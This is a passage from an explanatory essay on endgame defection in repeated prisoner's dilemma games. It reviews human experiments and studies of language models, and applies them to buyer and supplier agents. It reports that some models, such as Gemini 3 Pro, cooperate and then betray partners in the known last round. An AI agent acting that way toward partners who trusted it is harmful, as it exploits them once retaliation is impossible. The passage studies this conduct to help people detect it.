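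Players may also have cooperated because they guessed that they would meet again. With about fifty people in each group, any two players met seven to nine times on average over the month, though they could not recognize each other. To measure the effect of such meetings, Ghidoni, Cleave and Suetens (2018), in *Perfect and Imperfect Strangers in Social Dilemmas*, had 218 people in Tilburg play ten single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, redrawing partners after each. In groups of four, where the chance of meeting the same partner in the next round was one in three, people cooperated 30% of the time. In groups of six, where the chance was one in five, they cooperated 16% of the time, and when they could never meet again, 18%. In the month-long experiment the chance was only about one in fifty, so the prospect of meeting again probably explains little of the cooperation. Still, players had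 far more time to develop shared expectations over four hundred matches than over ten rounds.

The population was also closed, with nobody joining after the first day. *Does cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma unravel after ridiculously many repeated plays?*, a short account by Suri, one of the experimenters, limits the conclusion to "a closed population" with enough steadfast members. A market, by contrast, may attract newcomers who come to exploit the trust there.

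Mao and colleagues varied the share of steadfast players only in their simulations. Kölle, Quercia and Tripodi (2025), in *Social preferences under the shadow of the future*, varied the make-up of real groups. They asked people whether they would cooperate in a single round if the other player had already done so, and grouped them by their answers. The groups then played matches with no fixed end. After each round, the probability of another was 0.6, slightly too low for selfish players to sustain cooperation. People who had answered yes cooperated 72% of the time among themselves, compared with 18% among those who had answered no. Cooperation clearly depends on who is in the group, although these players did not know which round would be their last.

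### Steadfast AI agents

A developer could try to supply the steadfast minority by instructing some AI agents never to defect first. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, tested this with five small open language models, all far weaker than the leading models of 2026. Each group contained five copies of one model, and every pair played matches of exactly ten rounds. In some groups, the researchers instructed only two of the five copies to be forgiving and to avoid defecting at the end.

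The steadfast copies helped the others only in some models. The table compares this effect with the results of a separate test, in which each model played against programmed partners that were either generous or exploitative. Both columns are in percentage points.

| Model | Extra cooperation with generous partners over exploitative ones | Change in the other copies' cooperation when two of five were steadfast |
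|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53 | +14.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 33 | +11.8 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 2 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7 | −8.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −12 | −11.5 |

The first three are reasoning models and the last two are ordinary chat models. Five models are too few to establish a pattern, but the results roughly fit the theory that steadfast players can protect cooperation only if the others notice them and see a reason to keep their goodwill. It is less clear why the chat models cooperated less than before. The instructions were not fully reliable, since in all five models the steadfast copies cooperated less in mixed groups than when all five copies had the same instructions. Some of that drop was probably the mild retaliation the instructions allowed.

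Even if the instructions worked perfectly, steadfast agents might not last in a market. The people in the month-long experiment stayed steadfast although it cost them money, but a company can replace an agent that earns less than its competitors' agents. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever AI assistants earned more. Some assistants followed strategies that a language model had written to benefit the group, and others followed selfish ones. They played three group games in which nobody could retaliate against a particular individual. In groups of 64, only 9% to 19% of users still had a group-minded assistant at the end, compared with 57% to 91% in groups of four. The assistants in the groups of 64 achieved less than a quarter of the possible welfare.

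The same pressure could arise in matches between two agents. Each company gains a little by replacing a steadfast agent with one that defects in the last round, and at first the remaining trade hardly changes. But once the share of steadfast agents falls below the critical level, about 10% with the payoffs Mao and colleagues used, cooperation unravels for the selfish agents too.

Steadfast agents would last longer if others gained less by betraying them. An agent can refuse to defect first and still protect itself. In the contract example, the buyer's agent could keep paying every correct invoice in full, but resume testing the parts and stop paying in advance well before the fifty-second week.

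## Experiments in which the end is uncertain or only suspected

In the experiments described so far, everyone knew which round would be the last. Business partners often don't know when their relationship will end. A contract may run until either side gives notice, or a supplier may hear that the buyer is looking elsewhere. Experimenters have imitated such situations by ending matches at random, keeping the length secret, telling two partners different numbers of rounds, and asking people to make one choice in case the round is the last and another in case it isn't. Each experiment has two results, average cooperation over the match and the endgame effect, and one can change without the other.

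### A die against a fixed number of rounds

*Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2004) compared random endings with fixed ones among 390 undergraduates at UCLA. In half the sessions, a student rolled a four-sided die after every round, and the match continued with a probability of 0, 1/2 or 3/4. In the other half, matches lasted exactly one, two or four rounds, the average lengths those probabilities produce. No two students met twice, and no student's choices could influence the partners they met later.

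The table shows the percentage of students who cooperated in the longest matches of each kind. It covers the fourth to the tenth match, after students had some practice.

| Round | 3/4 chance of another round | Exactly four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.2 | 34.6 |
| 2 | 40.8 | 21.6 |
| 3 | 38.8 | 19.0 |
| 4 | 34.6 | 10.6 |

The random ending raised average cooperation and removed the collapse in round 4. Over all rounds, students cooperated about 38% of the time with the die and 21% of the time in the four-round matches. In the last of four known rounds, they cooperated about as rarely as in single-round matches. The known end also reduced cooperation in round 1, when students in both groups could expect three more rounds on average.

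The gap widened with experience. Cooperation fell from 32% in the first match to 21% in the tenth when matches had four rounds, and rose from 40% to 46% when a die decided whether a match continued. Overestimating the length of matches was not the reason students cooperated more with the die. In an additional experiment, Dal Bó asked participants to estimate the length of a randomly ending match, and 93% gave the correct number or a lower one.

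Dal Bó also tested the continuation-probability condition directly by using two sets of payoffs. By the formula in the first section, cooperation needs a continuation probability of at least 0.54 with the first set and 0.45 with the second, so a probability of 1/2 is slightly too low for the first and high enough for the second. At that probability, both players cooperated in 3% of rounds with the first set and 19% with the second. The second set had no such advantage in single-round matches.

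In *Infinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory*, Fréchette and Yuksel (2016) tested the same people before and after the condition stopped holding. Fifty students at New York University played twelve matches with a continuation probability of 0.75, under payoffs for which cooperation required a probability of only 0.29. They then played six matches with a lower reward for mutual cooperation, which raised the required probability to 0.86. First-round cooperation averaged 75% in the first twelve matches and 20% in the last six. The easier payoffs always came first, so the design cannot separate the effect of the new payoffs from that of experience, but experience alone is unlikely to explain such a large fall.

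The theory predicts behavior less well within a match. With a constant continuation probability, cooperation should be as common in round 4 as in round 1, yet in Dal Bó's random matches it fell from 46% to 35%. Some of that decline came from cooperators giving up on partners who had defected. But Duffy and colleagues found that cooperation fell with the round number even when subjects played against a computer that never defected first, which this explanation can't account for. They suggest that some people were "sniping", or defecting in the round they guessed would be the last. If so, a random end spreads endgame defections over the match, because players guess different last rounds.

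### Four ending rules for one long match

Dal Bó's matches were short. In *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments*, Normann and Wallace (2004) had 80 students at Royal Holloway in London play a single match of at least 22 rounds. Ten pairs played under each of four termination rules.

| What the players knew | Average cooperation, rounds 1–22 | Sharp fall in rounds 20–22 |
|---|---|---|
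| The match lasts exactly 22 rounds | 41.8% | Yes |
| It lasts at least 22 rounds | 51.1% | No |
| After round 22, each further round has a 1/6 chance | 60.0% | No |
| After round 22, each further round has a 5/6 chance | 61.3% | No |

Only the known end produced a clear endgame effect, but the differences in average cooperation between the rules were not statistically significant. These results are compatible because a fall in three of 22 rounds has little effect on the average. Without those three rounds, the cooperation rate under the known end would have been 44.2% instead of 41.8%.

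Normann and Wallace conclude that the ending rule does not matter much for average cooperation, but ten pairs per rule is thin evidence. Under the known end, one pair cooperated in all 44 of its choices and another in only one. With so much variation between pairs, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of twenty percentage points. The students also played only one match, so they had no earlier endings to learn from. In a later version, *The impact of the termination rule on cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma* (2011), Normann and Wallace suggest that people may need such practice before backward induction affects what they do. Dal Bó's students had that practice, and their cooperation did diverge between the two kinds of ending.

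In round 22, students in the group with the 1/6 chance knew that the match was five times as likely to stop as to continue. With these payoffs, cooperation requires a continuation probability of at least 0.31, so selfish players should defect in that round. Selfish players could foresee this from the start, so by backward induction they should defect in every earlier round too. But the students cooperated as often as those with the 5/6 chance, and their cooperation did not fall sharply as round 22 approached. Inexperienced people, at least, do not reliably act on a strong suspicion that a round will be the last.

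### Partners who hold different numbers

Two players can both be certain that their match will end but have no commonly known last round to reason back from. In *Time to Defect*, Bruttel, Güth and Kamecke (2007) created this situation by giving each player a private number. The two numbers differed by a fixed amount, and the higher one was the true length of the match. Each player thought their own number was equally likely to be the higher or the lower.

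Suppose the difference is five rounds and a player receives the number 15. The partner has either 10, in which case the match lasts 15 rounds, or 20, in which case it lasts 20. A partner with 20 would think the first player might have 25, and a player with 25 would think the partner might have 30. Each player knows a round by which the match must end, but no such limit is common knowledge, so backward induction has no commonly known last round to start from. The three economists show that constant defection is still an equilibrium, but so is cooperating until the round each player takes to be the last.

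Many players cooperated beyond their own number, which is surprising because they could by then work out when the match would end. Once a match continues past round 15, a player who holds 15 can infer that the partner holds 20 and that exactly five rounds remain. The partner will still not know in round 20 whether the match goes on to 25. The player with the lower number is therefore better informed and can defect just before the partner expects it. Many did not defect at once, but a player who cooperates in round 16 may still defect in round 20. The result is good evidence that doubt about the end delays defection, but much weaker evidence that it prevents a last betrayal.

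### One choice for the last round, another for the rest

Cooperation may fall in a known last round because some people were cooperating only strategically, or because sincere cooperators expected their partner to stop. *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation* (Reuben and Suetens, 2011) separated these explanations by having people choose what they would do if the round was the last and what they would do if it was not.

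Sixty people in Tilburg played this version in fixed pairs, with a 60% chance of another round each time. In every round, the first mover chose what to do if the round was the last and what to do if it was not. The second mover chose how to respond to cooperation and to defection in each of those two cases, and so did not have to guess what the first mover would do. After both had chosen, the computer disclosed whether the match was over and carried out the choices that applied. A second mover who returned cooperation in a continuing round but not in a last one was cooperating strategically.

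Cooperation averaged 48% in the choices for continuing rounds and 15% in those for last rounds. The second movers' answers fell into these groups:

| Second mover's plan | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Always defect | 44% |
| Return cooperation only if the match continues | 33% |
| Return cooperation in any round, including the last | 6% |
| Always cooperate | 5% |
| Other | 13% |

According to the full list of answers, second movers would have returned cooperation 48% of the time in a continuing round. In less than a third of those cases, about 14% of all answers, they would also have returned it in the last round. That share is smaller than the 40% of players in the month-long experiment who refused to defect first. The payoffs may explain part of the difference, since a lone defector in Tilburg got 33 points instead of the 22 for mutual cooperation, a much larger temptation than 7 instead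 of 5 in the month-long experiment. The people in Tilburg also played only one match, which lasted fewer than three rounds on average.

Reuben and Suetens then broke down the fall in cooperation, which was 33 percentage points in the pairs as they actually met. First movers who expected their partner to defect accounted for 18.6 percentage points, and second movers who stopped cooperating because there was no future accounted for 13.6. Second movers reacting to a first mover's defection added less than one percentage point. Anticipated betrayal therefore reduced cooperation more than betrayal itself did. The first movers were right to be wary. Only 21% of second movers would have returned cooperation in the last round, so a first mover would have earned about 12.5 points on average by cooperating and at least 15 by defecting.

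People may answer hypothetical questions differently from how they behave. As a check, two further groups of sixty knew before each round whether it was the last. In one of these groups, the second movers also saw the first mover's choice before making their own. Cooperation in that group was 42% in continuing rounds and 20% in last rounds, not significantly different from the main group.

The continuation probability of 0.60 was slightly below the 0.61 that cooperation requires with these payoffs, so fully selfish players who knew each other to be selfish would never have cooperated. In line with the theory of Kreps and colleagues, a little doubt about whether the other player is selfish is enough to change that. Reuben and Suetens calculate that a selfish second mover does better by building a reputation if more than 2.8% of first movers return cooperation even in the last round.

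### When the chance of another round falls

In the contract example, suppose the supplier and the buyer have no fixed end date, and the supplier at first puts the chance of another round at 0.9. It then comes to believe the chance is only 0.4 and will stay there. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and an unforgiving buyer, the chance of another round must be at least one half to sustain cooperation. At 0.4, the supplier can expect only two-thirds of a further round on average, so by defecting it gains 2 points now and loses 1.33 later.

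Defecting is now more profitable for the supplier than cooperating, although nobody has announced an end date and the supplier still thinks trade is fairly likely to continue next week. The buyer's agent may see no change. If it still estimates the chance of continued trade at 0.9, it will expect cooperation from a supplier that no longer has a selfish reason to cooperate.

A temporary risk that the relationship will end gives a supplier less reason to defect than a lasting one. Suppose the chance of continuing is 0.4 only this week, because the buyer is deciding whether to renew, and returns to 0.9 if the buyer says yes. Renewal would bring ten more rounds on average, so the supplier expects four further rounds and would lose 8 points by defecting to gain 2. With these payoffs, defection would be worthwhile only if the chance of renewal fell below 10%. The danger of defection is greatest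 after the buyer refuses to renew. Before that decision, a buyer who makes renewal depend on recent quality gives the supplier even more reason to cooperate.

An expected drop in the chance that a relationship will continue can also harm cooperation before the drop happens. If both sides know that the chance will fall permanently to 0.4 next month, selfish partners can reason back from that date just as they would from a known last round. The students in Normann and Wallace's experiment did not reason this way, but automated partners might.

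Language models have responded in opposite ways to a falling chance that a match will continue. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) reports tournaments in which the chance that a match would end after each round was 10%, 25% or 75%. In its account, Google's Gemini models became more ruthless as the expected match got shorter. After a partner had betrayed them, they returned to cooperation 3.4% of the time when the chance of ending was 10% and 1.7% when it was 25%. At 75% they always defected. OpenAI's models became more forgiving between 10% and 25%. The models date from 2025, and their successors may behave differently, but an agent evidently cannot assume that every AI partner will react to a shorter future purely out of self-interest.

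None of these experiments tested how to detect a suspected ending in a real business relationship, so the signs in the next table are only inferences from the continuation-probability condition.

| Sign | Why the supplier may see less future in the trade | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The usual renewal date passes without a new contract | It may expect no orders after the current ones | Slow paperwork |
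| Order volume keeps falling | Later orders are worth less, even if they come | Seasonal demand |
| A notice that another firm or agent will replace the supplier | It will not be there when the buyer retaliates | The successor belongs to the same firm and inherits its record |
| The supplier stops maintaining tools or staff that only this buyer uses | It may already plan to leave | General cost-cutting |
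| The supplier asks for larger payments in advance | It may want the money before it disappears | A temporary shortage of cash |

Falling orders reduce both the value of future trade and the chance that it will happen. If each order is 70% the size of the one before and the chance of another round is 0.7, a supplier should value the next order at 49% of the current one (0.7 × 0.7). Defection is then more profitable than cooperation, although neither the shrinking orders nor the chance of ending would make it so alone.

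The buyer's agent should also consider what its company has let the supplier see, because the supplier acts on its own estimate of when the relationship will end, which may be wrong. If a buyer cuts its orders while testing new software, the supplier could think the relationship is over and betray the buyer, though neither side had planned this. In that case, a binding order for next year might do more good than extra inspections.

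An agent that sees these signs should not respond by defecting first. Every sign in the table has an innocent explanation, and the Tilburg experiment showed how much cooperation people can lose by expecting the worst, even when they are right to expect it. The agent can instead resume tests and stop advance payments, as it would before a known end. Doing so does little harm if the alarm is false, whereas withholding payment for good parts would end a healthy relationship.

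### Hiding the end from a partner

If partners defect because they know the end, it is tempting to keep it from them. Hiding the length did remove the endgame effect in Normann and Wallace's experiment, and it has the same effect on language models. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models that knew the current round number but not that the match would stop after round 15 cooperated between 89% and 95% of the time right through to the last round. They had no way of finding out when it would stop. (Developers can also hide the end from agents while training them, which a later section takes up.)

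A partner in a market may find out when the relationship will end. In *Strategic ignorance in repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments*, Bruttel, Felgendreher and colleagues (2019) had 384 people in Jena play matches of 7 to 17 rounds. Before each match, each player could ask to know its exact length. Depending on the session, players learned the length privately, learned both the length and whether their partner had asked, or learned the length only under a rule that took both players' wishes into account. The table gives average cooperation at the end of the match.

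| Who knew the length | Second-last round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Both players | 38% | 14% |
| One player | 29% | 18% |
| Neither player | 33% | 30% |

When neither player knew when the match would end, the endgame effect nearly disappeared, but average cooperation was no higher. Uninformed pairs began with more cooperation than the others, but after round 4 they fell below the informed pairs, three rounds before the match could end. Neither the difference in the middle rounds nor the difference in total earnings was statistically significant. Bruttel and colleagues suspect that uninformed players worried that their partner would defect first, and so defected early themselves.

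These pairs were also unusual. Only 22% of players declined the information, and both players declined in only about one pair in twenty. People who prefer not to know may be more trusting to begin with. Declining did not work as a signal of good intentions, since even fewer players declined in the sessions where their partner would see the choice.

The pairs with one informed player are the most relevant to a buyer and a supplier. In the last round, the informed players defected significantly more often than their uninformed partners. Not knowing when the game would end kept the uninformed players from being tempted to defect, but it did not protect them from their partners' defection.

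A buyer's agent can only conceal an ending that the buyer controls, such as a plan to change suppliers. If the supplier intends to close a factory or sell its business, the supplier knows before the buyer does. Even the buyer's own plans are hard to conceal for long, since falling orders may reveal them. Partners also use experience to guess how long a relationship will last. *The Shadow of the Past* describes an experiment in which teams did not know the probability that a match would continue and could only judge it from earlier matches, and cooperation still unravelled towards the end of a match. Fréchette and Yuksel's students were more likely to start a match by cooperating if the previous one had been long, even though its length was uninformative because they knew that the chance of continuing was always 0.75.

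A random end that both sides agree to is a better defence than a secret end date, because neither side has anything to discover. For instance, a buyer and supplier could agree to hold a draw after each delivery, with a 5% chance of ending the contract. This would imitate Dal Bó's die, and neither side would have a date to count back from. But it would not restrain a supplier that has privately decided to leave before the draw ends the contract.

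## Twenty-five language models in ten-round matches

Hiding the last round keeps language models cooperating, but an AI agent working under a contract can usually see when the contract ends. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, April 2026) examines what models do when they know exactly how long a match will last. It tests 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Ten of these games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, measure cooperation.

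Each match was ten rounds with the same player. Before each choice, the prompt gave the model the rules, the payoffs, the history of the match, the current round number and the total number of rounds. Neutral letters such as J and F stood for cooperation and defection, so that the words would not influence the choice. Every match started with an empty history, so the models, unlike the students in Bielefeld and New York, could not learn from how earlier matches ended.

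Affonso tested the models in two groups. Sixteen mostly cheap models played one another, copies of themselves and simple programs, with five trials of each combination. Nine more capable models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, played only the programs, with one trial of each combination. The prisoner's dilemma had 13 programs, including constant cooperation, constant defection, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and random choice.

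### Three kinds of ending

The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices by some of the models, pooled over the cooperation games and all opponents.

| Model | Matches | All rounds | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72 | 71.5 | 100 | 79.2 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71 | 70.4 | 100 | 74.6 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90 | 70.9 | 100 | 75.6 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
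| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 69.0 | 100 | 73.6 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61 | 56.2 | 86.9 | 65.6 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 68 | 53.7 | 89.7 | 57.4 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56 | 35.7 | 62.5 | 41.1 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 616 | 8.3 | 12.8 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 378 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of last rounds, when its opponent could no longer respond. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated at least 54% of the time in each of the first nine rounds, but never in the tenth. Experienced players in New York acted similarly in the last round, cooperating 3% to 4% of the time. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated at all.

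Affonso treats these as three types of model: those that cooperate in more than half of last rounds, those whose cooperation falls from above 50% in round 9 to below 10% in round 10, and those whose cooperation stays below 20% throughout. Three of the nine models in the table fit none of these. GPT-4.1 misses the second definition by three percentage points, although its cooperation collapsed in the same way. Sonnet 4.5 stopped cooperating at the end in only some of its matches.

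GPT-5 Nano is a poor partner, but it can't betray anyone late because it never earns their trust. The risk of late betrayal comes from models like Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1, and it can't be predicted from their average cooperation rates. Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, for example, had similar overall rates of 69% and 71%, but in the last round Sonnet 4.5 cooperated only 32% of the time, compared with 59% for Sonnet 4.6.

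### How much the opponents explain

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 33 of its 61 matches in round 9 and in none in round 10. Some of the fixed programs it played keep cooperating for as long as the model does, so the drop can't be explained by the programs defecting first. With no cooperation in 61 matches, the model's true rate of cooperation in round 10 is probably below about 5% under these conditions.

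Defecting only in the last round is also the best selfish plan against tit-for-tat or the grim trigger, and Affonso compares the pattern to the reputation-building in the theory of Kreps and colleagues. But the programs could not foresee the last-round defection and defect before it, so the test doesn't show whether two copies of Gemini 3 Pro would start defecting in round 9 or earlier. Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper model that did play other models, also abruptly stopped cooperating at the end.

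Opus 4.6 is harder to interpret. It always cooperated in round 1 and then mostly copied its opponent, cooperating 93% of the time after the opponent had cooperated and 4.5% after the opponent had defected. Much of its defection was therefore retaliation. In the prisoner's dilemma, three of the 13 programs open by defecting and a fourth chooses at random. If the other nine open by cooperating, a model that copied its opponent's first move would cooperate in round 2 of about 73% of matches, and Opus 4.6 did so in 71%.

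Retaliation explains the later decline less well. Opus 4.6's cooperation fell from 79% in round 5 to 56% in round 9, yet most of the programs never defect unless the model does so first. Affonso's counts imply that the model defected about 34 times immediately after its opponent had cooperated. If most of those defections came in rounds 7 to 9, Opus 4.6 showed an endgame effect before the last round. If they came earlier, the decline may consist of exchanges of defections that the model started and the programs continued. Affonso reports the replies only for all rounds combined, so either explanation is possible.

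For the same reason, Opus 4.6 probably cooperated with reliable partners more often in the last round than its overall rate of 57% suggests. The exact rate depends on how many of its opponents were still cooperating in round 9. If 72% were, which is their average over the first nine rounds, Opus 4.6 cooperated with about 77% of them in round 10. If only 59% were, it cooperated with 93% of them, the same rate as in the rest of the match, and there was no special last-round effect. Either rate may still be too low for a partner to stop checking.

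The samples are small too. Opus 4.6 cooperated in 40 of 72 matches in round 9 and 41 in round 10, so its true last-round rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 68%. The 72 matches also include different games, which vary in how many points a player gives up by cooperating in the last round. Defecting against a cooperative partner gains 1 point in the mildest prisoner's dilemma and 4 in the harshest.

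Affonso's trial counts are also inconsistent. The paper gives a total of 51,906 trials, but attributes 54,560 to the group of sixteen models and about 3,300 to the group of nine. The total is the figure to trust, because the entries in the catalogue of models add up to exactly 51,906, with 47,969 trials for the sixteen models and 3,937 for the nine. The 54,560 was probably the number planned. If so, about 12% of the planned trials are missing, and the paper does not explain why. The missing trials matter little for the last-round results of the capable models, which come from the group of nine.

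### Sincere cooperation or a missed calculation

A model may cooperate in the last round because it puts some value on treating its partner well, or because it fails to consider that no rounds follow. Affonso favours the first explanation for the Claude models and suggests that their training made cooperation an end in itself. The evidence is that their written explanations mention fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round. But Affonso measured this by counting words, and a model's explanation need not reflect what produced its choice. Affonso also concedes that these models may not be inclined to apply backward induction when deciding whether to cooperate.

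Defecting in the last round requires no backward induction, since a player only has to notice that the partner can't respond. A model as capable as Opus 4.6 can probably work that out. Affonso's data could help settle the question, because the 38 games include the centipede game, in which two players take turns either taking the larger share of a growing pot or passing. A player who reasons back from the end takes it at once. If a model reasons correctly there and still cooperates in round 10 of a prisoner's dilemma, it is unlikely to be cooperating out of ignorance. The paper does not make this comparison model by model.

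Even sincere cooperation might depend on a model's instructions. Affonso planned to give the models different goals but did not do so on a large scale. A company that deploys a purchasing agent will probably tell it to save money, and these results don't show whether Opus 4.6 would still cooperate in most last rounds with that instruction.

Smaller models do seem to miss the calculation. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested six open models of the Qwen 2.5 family, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Four copies of a model played ten rounds of a public goods game. Each received 20 tokens per round and chose how many to put into a shared pot, which paid every player 0.4 tokens for each token put in. If everyone gives everything, each player ends the round with 32 tokens instead of 20. But a player always gains 0.6 tokens for each token it keeps, including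 in the last round.

People in a comparable experiment gave an average of 0.91 fewer tokens each round, while the models' contributions stayed level or rose. The largest model gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another than when the game would last exactly ten rounds. Smaller models gave about the same in both cases. But when Teo added the sentence "This is the final round" to the prompt, even the largest model kept giving its usual amount at all but one of the randomness settings.

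Teo concludes that these models recall a response that suits a type of game rather than working out how to play the current round. The largest one had apparently learned that people cooperate more in open-ended games, without learning why. The final-round test was not ideal, because the sample prompt lists only two earlier rounds of a ten-round game before announcing the last one, and a model might reasonably disregard that announcement. Still, contributions stayed level over full games, which also supports Teo's conclusion. To reconcile this result with Affonso's, Teo notes that Affonso tested larger models and that reasoning back from the end of a game may appear only above a certain size.

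If so, greater capability could make late betrayal more likely. A weak model may keep cooperating in the last round because it doesn't see the opportunity to betray, while a more capable successor may see it. But the Claude models in Affonso's test cooperated at the end even though they were far more capable than Qwen 2.5, so capability alone doesn't determine whether a model betrays its partner late.

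Models can also cooperate for a bad reason. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* reports tournaments in which each model was told the chance of the match ending after each round and asked to maximise its total score. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices.

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2 | 87.6 |
| 25% | 76.8 | 87.1 |
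| 75% | 2.2 | 95.7 |

Selfish players can sustain cooperation only if the match has at least a one-half chance of continuing. The first two rows meet that condition and the third doesn't, so Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its behaviour where a selfish player should, according to the theory. GPT-4o mini cooperated most where it had least to gain. In one explanation, it mentioned the 75% chance of ending and then argued that cooperating "could foster trust" and lead to more cooperation if the match went on. That reasoning is strategic, but it doesn't justify cooperating, because the match would probably end first.

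An observer who saw only GPT-4o mini's choices could have taken it for a sincere cooperator. In this tournament, strategies gained or lost copies between phases depending on how well they scored. GPT-4o mini had disappeared by the third of five phases, while Gemini 2.5 Flash held 16 of the 24 places at the end. Each setting had only one tournament, so the exact numbers could easily have been different.

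The wording of a prompt can change how a model plays even when the rules stay the same. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, repeated Dal Bó's experiment with six models from 2024 and early 2025. In one version, the models were told that there would be a single round. In another, they were told that the match would continue after each round with a probability of zero, which amounts to the same thing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated 37.5% of the time in the first version and 100% in the second. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, both reasoning models, almost always defected in both, while people cooperated about 10% of the time in each. Each model made only 32 choices per version, but the difference between 12 cooperative choices and 32 is too large to be chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet evidently reacted to the mention of further rounds, even though their probability was zero.

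Last-round defection may likewise follow a rule of thumb. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (October 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.20, in a game where a group has ten rounds to fill a common pool. If the pool falls short of its target, the players risk losing what they have kept. One model skipped its last contribution in 93% of cases, whether or not the group still needed it. When the group met the target early, the model almost never stopped contributing before the last round.

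A selfish player who kept track of the pool would do the opposite. It would stop paying once the group was sure to reach the target, but would pay in the last round if its own money depended on it. This model seems to have followed a simple rule against paying in the last round, even at some risk to itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly stopped in the last round only when the group had already reached the target. Stopping then was not a betrayal, because another payment would have helped nobody. To distinguish betrayal from thrift, a test has to record both whether the model made the last contribution and how much that contribution was worth to the others.

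### Tests that cannot show an endgame effect

Cooperation in the last round means little if the models don't know that it is the last. The prompts in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* contained no information about match length, but the paper's first version, released in March 2026, described matches of random length with a known maximum. It compared the models' high cooperation with the constant defection that backward induction predicts. The corrected version withdraws the comparison.

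The same problem recurs in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, November 2026), in which copies of Gemma 3 12B played 30 rounds without knowing how many there would be. In one match that the paper describes in detail, two copies that could exchange messages kept cooperating largely to the end. This gives some evidence about how messages help to repair trust, which the experiment was meant to study, but it doesn't show whether the models would resist a last chance to defect.

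A test can also show an endgame effect that isn't there. The first version of the audit reported "strategic defection timing" in Kimi K2, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The experimenters had limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, or pieces of text, and Kimi K2 often used all of them on hidden reasoning and returned nothing. Their program recorded each empty answer as a defection, which happened in 1,498 of the model's 1,920 choices. These empty answers largely accounted for an apparent decline in cooperation to 76% across all seven models.

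Gemini 3 Pro's zero in round 10 is unlikely to be an error of this kind. Affonso allowed at least 4,096 tokens per answer and excluded unreadable answers, which made up less than 1% of the total, instead of counting them as defections. But anyone who tests an agent before relying on it should read some of the last-round answers as well as the scores.

### One version says little about the next

Cooperation also changed sharply between versions of the same model. The table compares successive versions that faced the same kinds of opponents, using each model's average over all rounds of the cooperation games.

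| Line of models | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, small | GPT-4.1 Mini: 38.5% | GPT-5 Mini: 6.3% |
| OpenAI, large | GPT-5.3: 23.0% | GPT-5.4: 48.4% |
| Google, fast | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 28.5% | Gemini 3 Flash: 56.8% |
| Google, large | Gemini 3 Pro: 56.2% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 35.7% |
| Anthropic, mid-sized | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 69.0% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 70.9% |

The changes have no common direction. Affonso emphasises that OpenAI's models became less cooperative and Google's more so, but within each company the small and large models moved in opposite directions. The size of the change doesn't match the size of the version update either, since cooperation fell by 20 percentage points from Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro. Only Anthropic's average barely changed, although its last-round rate nearly doubled.

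Affonso exaggerates in warning that a company that replaces GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often. GPT-4o Mini defected in about half of its choices and GPT-5 Mini in 94%, so the real increase is less than twofold. The factor of 33 is the ratio between the cooperation rates of GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano, a smaller model. Switching to GPT-5 Mini would still matter a great deal to a business partner, because the agent would cooperate in about one choice in sixteen instead of one in two.

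Comparisons between the two groups of models need more caution because their opponents differed. The larger Claude Opus 4.6 was more cooperative than Claude Haiku 4.5, but the difference is smaller than their average cooperation rates of 72% and 40% suggest. Haiku 4.5 played other models as well as programs, and its opponents cooperated in only half of the rounds, compared with 72% for those of Opus 4.6. When the opponent had just cooperated, Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time and Haiku 4.5 69%.

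All these results are for particular model versions under particular prompts. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each released newer models since Affonso's study appeared, and a buyer can't use its figures to predict how those will behave in the last week of a contract. A one-year contract can also outlast the model behind the supplier's agent. Suppose the buyer tests that agent in January and finds that it cooperates to the end, but the supplier moves it to a new version in October. The agent keeps its name and its record of good deliveries, but the January test is now weak evidence of how it will behave in December. The buyer could require notice of such changes and repeat the test after each one, telling the agent which round is last and running enough matches to judge that round separately.

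## Agents trained by reward: Diplomacy and repeated games

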